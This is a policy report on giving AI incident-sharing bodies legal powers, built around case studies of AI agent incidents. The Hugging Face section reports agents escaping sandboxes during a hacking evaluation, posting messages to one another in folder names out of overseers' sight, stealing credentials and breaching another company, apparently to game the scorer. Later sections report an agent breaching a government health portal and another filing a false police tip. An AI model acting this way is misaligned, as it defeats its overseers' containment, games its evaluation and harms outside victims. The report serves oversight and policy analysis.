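# How voluntary AI incident-sharing bodies could gain statutory powers

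## What AI incident-sharing bodies are and what a legal power would add

AI incident-sharing bodies are organizations through which AI developers tell one another, and sometimes governments, about weaknesses, attacks and failures. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies join by choice, and the Forum's only power over them comes from their agreement and the threat of exclusion. If it asks a member what went wrong in a test, it cannot force the member to answer.

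Other industries also started with voluntary arrangements, and some moved beyond them. Several European states have written existing computer security teams into law, and the North American electricity industry's reliability council, which began as a voluntary association of utilities, now enforces binding rules. Whether an AI body could do the same became a pressing question in the summer of 2026, when AI agents run by one company broke into another's systems and outsiders had to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose.

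### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or got past a control meant to prevent it. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes one from May 8. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) received a training exercise that it could not finish without the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages and one of the few tools it could use.

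A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or its surrounding software that someone can exploit. Artifactory had several. Two months after the failed attempt, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

Sources draw these distinctions differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. Where a statute creates a duty to report, its definition of the term determines which events the duty covers.

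### CERTs and ISACs

Computer security has two older kinds of body that do similar work. A CERT, or computer emergency response team, receives reports of security incidents, works out what happened, warns others who may be exposed and presses the maker of the faulty software for a fix. The US Defense Department's research agency funded the first one at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program known as the Morris worm disabled a sizable part of the early internet. Many governments now have a national team, which European law calls a CSIRT. Traditionally, a CERT advises victims who ask for help.

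An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) serves a single sector, such as banking or electricity, and its members usually run it. When a bank spots a new attack, it sends the technical traces to the center, whose analysts remove whatever identifies the bank and warn the other members. ISACs spread in the United States after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to form them. The Frontier Model Forum resembles an ISAC more than a CERT because it circulates information among member firms and does not take emergency calls from the public.

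### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
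| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum believes it quickly loses value once participants fear that a disclosure will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. Reporting starts when an event meets a set definition and the company must notify an authority, usually under a law. Response is the practical work of limiting the damage, and a duty to report does not by itself provide the people to do it.

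The Forum only shares information about incidents. In slides of the same title for a workshop two days later, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It would also leave lesser events, including many near misses, to voluntary channels, arguing that broad mandates make serious cases harder to spot among minor ones and discourage early warnings. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum is an association of the companies that a mandate would bind. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, instead recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those that occur in training and internal testing.

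### Legal powers and legal protections

A statutory power is authority, given by legislation, to require others to do something whether or not they agree. A body with this power might order a developer to file a report, hand over its logs or admit investigators, and refusing would have legal consequences.

A legal protection, by contrast, makes sharing less risky but leaves the choice to the company. Suppose a statute gives immunity from suit to any developer that tells a sharing body about a failure. The developer's lawyers then have one less reason to advise silence, but a developer that stays silent still breaks no law.

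Proposals often combine mandatory reporting with safe harbors, which shelter companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. GovAI's brief, for instance, proposes wider mandatory reporting and a trial of safe harbors. Only the mandate would compel a company that prefers not to report.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI turned some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. What followed involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with no direct internet access.

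There had been warnings. By May 26, agents in training had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic took Artifactory down, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

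The next day agents got back online through a different flaw. They left messages for one another in the names of Artifactory's folders. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack that grew out of it. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own secrets when they opened it. Later that day agents were running commands on those servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the platform's dataset-processing workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

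Hugging Face and METR gave different accounts of the intrusion's purpose. In a forensic summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face described the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. It based this account on about 17,600 recovered actions and presented it as an inference. METR's researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

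Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, that it had closed the entry points and informed law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, with no visible connection to Hugging Face. The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

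OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later technical report supports a narrower claim, that the team detected agents misbehaving in OpenAI's own systems six days after the break-in at Hugging Face, and identified Hugging Face as the victim by comparing information with the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been informed. That account fits the dates if the earlier alerts are set aside.

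Governments learned of the breach mostly through informal contact. European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI had told them directly before the matter became public, and that they had not yet decided whether to follow up more formally (Chee, 2026). The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by July 23, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On July 31, the chairman and the ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee were still requesting a briefing, in a letter that did not order one (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

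### What outsiders could not require

California already required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Brandon Pho reported in Mission Local. The law covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, and the breach began inside an evaluation, even though it damaged another company.

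The EU authorities received a notice, but EU rules did not require an independent outside investigation, as GovAI points out, or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. In July the Commission also could not yet compel OpenAI to add to what it had volunteered. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had explained, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the Commission's AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the date as August 2, three weeks after the breach. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to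 more than 30 AI companies by August 26.

METR and Redwood Research got more access, at OpenAI's invitation. Three researchers spent six days on the company's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts, and they praised its openness. But OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope, and the company could redact non-public information. The public knows about the May warnings chiefly from OpenAI's technical report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. The reviewers also wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a statutory right of entry would not need to be invited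 back.

Courts can compel a company, but they act slowly and on one defendant at a time. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under the state's general law against unfair business practices, seeking civil penalties and changes in how the company operates. According to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

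The Frontier Model Forum had less power than any of these authorities. OpenAI was a member and could share whatever the members' voluntary agreement allowed. Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, was not among the six members the Forum listed in May. Immunity from lawsuits might have made it easier for OpenAI to warn other developers on July 5, when its responders found the compromised package store, but OpenAI could still have kept the discovery to itself.

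Creating a body with the legal power to demand that warning raises three questions. The first is how the body would gain the power. A legislature might name the existing organization in law, move its work into a government agency, or put its rules under a regulator's control. The second is whose consent the change would need, given that the members signed up for something voluntary. The third is whether the power would bind only the members or every developer above a legal threshold.

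## The voluntary AI bodies of 2025 and 2026 and what they cannot demand

A legislature could strengthen one of a few existing or proposed AI bodies instead of creating a new one. The Frontier Model Forum is a closed group of competing developers. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would include a much wider range of companies. The AI Incident Database has no members and collects reports of AI failures from the public. Their requests differ, but a company can lawfully ignore any of them.

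### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its founding mandate included creating a secure way for companies and governments to exchange safety information. Its early efforts were modest. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or OpenAI published its threat reports.

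In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
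- Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or acting without human direction.

These categories describe weaknesses and dangers rather than events. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have shared what it had learned about its models' hacking ability without giving the other members a timeline of what went wrong.

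The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe model development | Create training data that closes known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats |
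| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Improve systems that spot abnormal behavior, intrusion or misuse |
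| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

This is a limited-use rule, which restricts what a recipient may do with reported information. A company that explains how someone broke its safeguards should be able to expect its rivals to repair their own models and not exploit the knowledge commercially. But the list does not mention warning a company outside the agreement. If OpenAI had told the other members in early July about the flaws in its package store, they could have checked their own systems, but nothing on the list clearly allowed them to alert Hugging Face.

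Competition law and the need to protect trade secrets also give companies reason to keep the exchange narrow. Rivals that discuss their products and plans risk an accusation of collusion. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, outlines legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it does not give the terms.

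The Forum's published accounts mention no minimum contribution and no penalty for a member that shares nothing. The other members could presumably pressure or exclude a silent member, but exclusion would cut them off from the company whose information they wanted.

In April 2026 members shared information about model copying, in which an outsider collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a rival system on them. This case favors voluntary sharing because the company that reports the copying is its victim and every member has an interest in stopping the practice. A developer whose agents have broken into someone else's servers has much less to gain from telling its competitors.

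The Forum calls the first year's results promising. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum drew on the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests (about biology or computer security, say) that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It credits the exchange with concrete security improvements at member firms. Those benefits are plausible, but the February and May accounts do not give the number of items shared, the firms that supplied them or the time between discovery and sharing. An outsider cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or whether two supply most of the material.

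The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring exchanges with governments. It still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified before a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

The Forum recommends keeping incident sharing separate from mandatory reporting, so that nothing a company says in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report it. If the Forum gained the legal power to demand reports, its members would have to consider the risk of triggering that duty every time they spoke to it.

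### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia and other technology companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open-source security tools. Its founders included Hugging Face, IBM and Cisco (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock and Visa (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

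That day the alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would make sure that affected parties heard about them, look for controls that kept failing and publish recommendations. Its reviews would cover the model, the software around it, the people operating it and the suppliers. Governance would be independent so that no single vendor controls the findings.

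SAFE would therefore cover events that the Forum's three categories capture only indirectly. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be SAFE's most valuable material. When an agent probes a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the attempt, although other companies running similar agents could learn from it. Krell added that existing channels for software flaws suit such cases badly because an agent's misbehavior often leaves no faulty code to patch.

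Unlike the Forum's published terms, the SAFE draft sets deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reported deadlines of 72 hours, four business days and 30 days. A commentary by the technology company TinyFish lists two more steps, one at the beginning and one at the end.

| Deadline | Expected step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify the affected organization |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may have been exposed |
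| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings |
| 90 days | Report on the progress of repairs |

Two of these periods also appear in binding law. European data protection law generally gives an organization 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, and US securities rules give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after judging it material. A company that misses those deadlines can face a penalty. The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as an exercise in learning rather than blame or enforcement, so a participant that missed a deadline would break only a voluntary commitment. The 30-day publication commitment is also "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", a phrase that a cautious legal department could interpret broadly.

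The events of July give some idea of what the deadlines might achieve. Suppose SAFE had existed, OpenAI had been a member, and it had treated the takeover of its package store, which responders discovered on July 5, as a reportable incident. Its confidential report would have been due around July 9, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. To turn that report into a useful warning, SAFE's analysts would have had to work very fast and foresee that agents would use a different flaw to attack Hugging Face. More likely, the report would have prompted someone outside OpenAI to question whether it should have resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

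Companies would also report at their own legal risk. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff's lawyer could request the detailed logs that a company had preserved for SAFE. The SAFE announcement cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, but that system gives pilots and other aviation workers more protection. NASA removes identifying details from their reports, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who report unintentional violations. An industry alliance can promise confidentiality among its participants, but only governments and legislatures can protect companies from a regulator's penalties or a victim's lawsuit.

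OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, and they and Meta were still outside it on October 9, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He also acknowledged that commercial pressure would lead some members to ask whether sharing was in their interest. OpenAI and Google had earlier signed the open letter on open-source AI that led to the alliance, so their absence does not mean they oppose its general aims.

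SAFE had not started work by September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Even if the alliance adopts the draft unchanged, the deadlines will apply to the companies whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents only if those companies accept them.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database avoids the problem of membership by relying on public information. Its founder, the machine-learning safety researcher Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018. Anyone can submit an account of harm involving an AI system, usually a news report, and editors decide whether to add it to the public collection. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically recorded their failures, while AI companies had no shared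 record of theirs and kept repeating the same mistakes.

McGregor looks first inside the firm for what holds companies back, and advises them to begin by integrating their legal and engineering efforts. This implies a split in which engineers know what failed and lawyers weigh the risk of disclosing it. Lawyers may worry that a failed test engineers find instructive could become evidence for a future claim.

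McGregor also argues, in Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. No single company can solve this problem. Aviation earns more trust, McGregor argues, because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. A careful AI developer that published all its failures would have no such statistics to compare them with, and might look worse than a competitor that published nothing.

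This is an argument for government collection, and McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents. McGregor has long experience of cataloging failures, but the argument includes no measurement of how often companies stay silent or why. The database cannot provide one either, because a failure that never becomes known outside the company produces no news report for anyone to submit.

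### Schemes that began with governments

Governments have started voluntary schemes of their own. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's AI center and the national cyber director. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

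Members run the usual ISAC, but the government would lead the planned center and could give it access to intelligence that companies lack. The center is also intended to serve many organizations that don't develop AI. A hospital or a power company, for example, needs to know when someone is attacking the AI tools it has bought. But the plan did not itself oblige developers to provide that information.

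The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is another voluntary scheme started by government rather than industry. A clearinghouse is a central place to send and obtain information. As with the AI-ISAC, official sponsorship may make companies more willing to take part, especially those that want government contracts or goodwill, but a company can decline without breaking the law.

A more prominent promise came in September 2026, when President Donald Trump met technology leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They signed what Trump called a "constitution", under which the companies would police themselves. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A moral obligation may matter to executives who accepted it in public, but it does not give officials grounds to demand a company's log files.

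### The standards body that three developers are planning

OpenAI announced on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that, according to people familiar with the plan, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

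*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the organization that regulates US brokerage firms. They originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

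Without that oversight, the resemblance to FINRA is limited. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a rule cannot leave and keep trading. The AI companies had not set out any enforcement powers for their body. If it starts as a purely private association, it could write a stricter reporting standard than SAFE's but could not make a developer that refused to join follow it.

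### How late voluntary disclosure can be

A government can go months without learning that an AI agent has breached its systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal and accessed private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologized in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026).

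At least two months therefore passed between the breach and the notice, but the reason for the delay is unclear from those dates alone. OpenAI may have known in June and withheld a warning all summer, or it may have discovered the breach only in September. In the second case, its monitoring had failed, and a faster notification procedure would have made little difference.

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. According to The Pulse of NH, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying anything or sending destructive content, but not from filling in forms.

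Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and stopped the testing process. It told the police on October 7, according to a BBC account carried by bdnews24 (*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police*, 2026). Two days later it published a report on this and other unintended actions. The company said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026).

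Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip the model had sent and another nine to notify the police. The police department called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, without separating the two. Nine days is slow by the standard of the SAFE draft, which calls for immediate notice to an affected organization. But a legal duty to report that begins when a company becomes aware of an event would have shortened only those nine days, and the police would still have learned of the tip more than ten weeks after the model sent it.

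The tip did little practical harm because the site's spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. By the definitions used here, it was closer to a near miss than an incident, since it could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them toward an innocent person but did neither. A mandatory scheme restricted to serious harm might not have covered it.

A law's power to compel reporting also depends on how clearly it defines what companies must report. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and had not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office. LawAI suggests this may be partly due to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

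These two delays don't show that voluntary disclosure is usually slow. The cases are public because the affected governments eventually found out, and nobody outside the companies can count the events that remain undetected or undisclosed. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was slow to detect the attack but quick to disclose it once it had identified the victim. An outside body would need access to the companies' logs, including those from periods when they reported nothing, to find out which pattern is typical.

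## The kinds of legal power an incident body can hold

A statute can strengthen an incident body in six ways, ranging from official recognition, which places no obligations on companies, to the power to penalize them. These are listed below roughly in order of how much they intrude on a company. A legislature can grant the powers separately, so a body may receive compulsory reports but have no way to check them. It can also divide the powers between institutions, with an agency giving orders and a court imposing fines.

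### Six powers, from recognition to penalty

A government gives an organization official recognition by naming it, in law or by formal notice, as the place to send incident information. This usually takes the legal form of a designation. The government may then require the organization to provide certain services, such as a 24-hour help desk. Companies that want to share information know whom to contact, but they have no legal duty to deal with the organization.

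A reporting duty requires a company to tell the body, within a set time and without being asked, about any event that meets the legal definition. The time limit usually starts when the company notices the event, so the duty depends on the company's own monitoring and on its judgment of whether the event meets the definition. If a company breaks the law by not reporting an event, the body may never find out.

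A power to demand information lets the body require logs, test results or written answers whenever it needs them for its statutory functions, even if nobody has reported anything. Some of these powers are narrow. For example, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue subpoenas to find out who owns a vulnerable system. A company that refuses may face a court order or prosecution. However, the company still prepares what it hands over, and the body has to know what to ask for.

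A power to investigate or inspect lets the body's staff enter premises, interview employees and examine systems. The company must give them access, usually after a serious incident or when the body suspects a violation, and obstructing them is commonly an offense in itself. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes such a power for a US government agency, whose investigators could query the AI system extensively, see some of its inner workings and read the relevant documents.

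A power to order action lets the body make a company repair a flaw, disconnect a system or stop an activity. A finding or an urgent threat triggers the order, and a company that disobeys risks a penalty even if it thinks the order is technically mistaken. Ortega would require every relevant AI provider, not only the company that had the incident, to adopt the security improvements that the agency drew from its investigation.

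Finally, a body may be able to fine a company or withdraw its license for failing in one of these duties. Penalties produce no information directly, but without them a company can treat these duties as optional. If a company refuses to pay a fine, the body can ask a court to collect it.

### India's CERT-In

India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, holds several of these powers under one section of one statute. The government established it by a notification in February 2003, according to India Code, the official index of Indian legislation. It has operated since 2004 and gained statutory backing in 2009, according to Argus Partners' *CERT-In's Six Hour Reporting Rule for Cyber Security Incidents*. CERT-In never had members who joined by choice, so it shows how the powers work but not how a voluntary body could acquire them.

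Section 70B of India's Information Technology Act, reproduced in Lawgist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*, makes CERT-In the national agency for collecting and analyzing information on cyber incidents, issuing alerts and coordinating emergency measures. For those purposes, CERT-In "may call for information and give direction" to service providers, data centers, companies and "any other person". Anyone who fails to comply faces up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The maximum fine rose from 100,000 rupees to 10 million (about $120,000) on November 30, 2023, according to a memorandum from the IT ministry (MeitY), *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023).

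CERT-In cannot impose these penalties itself. A court can take up a case only after a complaint from an officer whom CERT-In has authorized. The Government of India's 2014 rules for CERT-In add several steps before that complaint. An officer of at least deputy secretary rank may demand information, and a more senior officer issues directions. If a company misses the deadline in a direction, the officer who issued it has two days to report this to CERT-In's director general. A review committee of five officials, chaired by the head of the ministry, then considers the case. Section 70B does not explicitly give CERT-In the right to enter a company's premises, so inspection is the clearest gap in its powers.

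The 2014 rules told companies to report incidents "within a reasonable time". CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued that April, replaced this with a much stricter regime:

- Companies and government organizations must report 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing them or hearing of them from someone else. The types include data leaks, unauthorized access and suspicious activity affecting AI systems.
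- They must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days and hand them over with an incident report or on demand.
- When CERT-In orders it, they must act against an incident or supply information, in near real time if the order requires that.
- Cloud and virtual private network (VPN) providers, among others, must record who their customers are and keep the records for at least five years after a customer leaves.

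CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* (2022) softened some of this. A first report may be incomplete, and CERT-In promised to seek penalties only for deliberate non-compliance. But the duty to report falls on whichever organization notices the incident, no contract can transfer it, and it overrides any promise of confidentiality to a customer. Companies did not have to report vulnerabilities unconnected with an incident until June 2026, when CERT-In told technology vendors in new guidelines to report serious vulnerabilities immediately to it and to every affected Indian customer, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In's New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines* (2026).

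The rules bar CERT-In from identifying an organization that reports or suffers an incident without that organization's written consent or a court order. But they also allow disclosure to "stakeholders" for national security and several other purposes, including "enhancing cyber security in the country", so a cautious lawyer would still worry about disclosure.

### Industry's objections and the government's reply

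Industry groups objected to the 2022 directions almost at once, but in May the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, refused to change the six-hour reporting limit. He argued, in remarks carried by NDTV, that investigators need immediate reports to understand what happened because attackers move on quickly. He said VPN companies that would not keep the required records could leave India. He also called six hours "very generous" because some countries were stricter, according to The Quint's *FAQ*.

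Eleven industry associations, with members including Google, Facebook and HP, then wrote to CERT-In on May 26. Udayavani's *New cyber security rule to make doing business in India tougher* (2022) reports that they wanted 72 hours to report an incident instead of six, because in the first six hours a company often cannot tell whether it has had a reportable incident, and its staff should be containing the damage. They considered the definition of an incident far too broad, since outsiders probe and scan corporate networks every day. They also warned that the logs could become a security risk by showing how a company defends itself. One signatory added that the softer FAQs gave companies no legal certainty because they were not a legal document.

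Business Standard reported that an Indian association representing Facebook, Google and Reliance predicted an "environment of fear rather than trust" and asked for a year's delay. The government granted much less, giving small and medium-sized firms until September 25, 2022 to comply with the directions. Data centers, cloud companies and VPN providers got the same extra time to verify their customers' details, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Delaying the inevitable* (2022). The six-hour rule took effect for larger companies in June.

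The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2022) raised a different objection. It argued that section 70B lets CERT-In direct a particular company to do a particular thing, and that CERT-In had exceeded its authority by using that power to write general rules for the whole economy. Whether or not an Indian court would agree, a statute for an AI body can prevent the same argument by stating whether the body may issue individual orders, general rules or both.

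### A duty that depends on noticing

In October 2026 CERT-In warned that AI agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organizations and read business records, including personal data. None of the victims had noticed, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026), so the six-hour reporting period had never started for them. CERT-In learned of the intrusions from the AI developers, which had found them in internal reviews.

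CERT-In called those reports voluntary, but under a literal reading of its FAQs they may have been mandatory, because the duty to report applies to any entity that notices an incident, wherever it is based. On that reading, a foreign developer whose AI agent breaks into an Indian company would have to report it within six hours of finding out. CERT-In's description suggests that it either did not read the duty that way or wanted to encourage the companies that had come forward.

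In November, CERT-In's new audit guidelines for AI systems restated the six-hour and 180-day rules and added requirements for monitoring and independent audits. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that the depth and frequency of an audit will depend on the system's risk. The monitoring and audit requirements partly address the main difficulty, which is detecting incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs before reporting in July that its models had broken into three organizations, two of which had not noticed, according to the Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. As with the false police tip, a shorter deadline alone would not have revealed those cases sooner.

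### Where AI laws stand on the scale

Most laws written for AI developers go no further than a reporting duty backed by a fine. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for several others, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims.

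SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but in both cases only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, though not during a test designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, which helps explain why California officials found it fell below the threshold.

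New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline and higher maximum fines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

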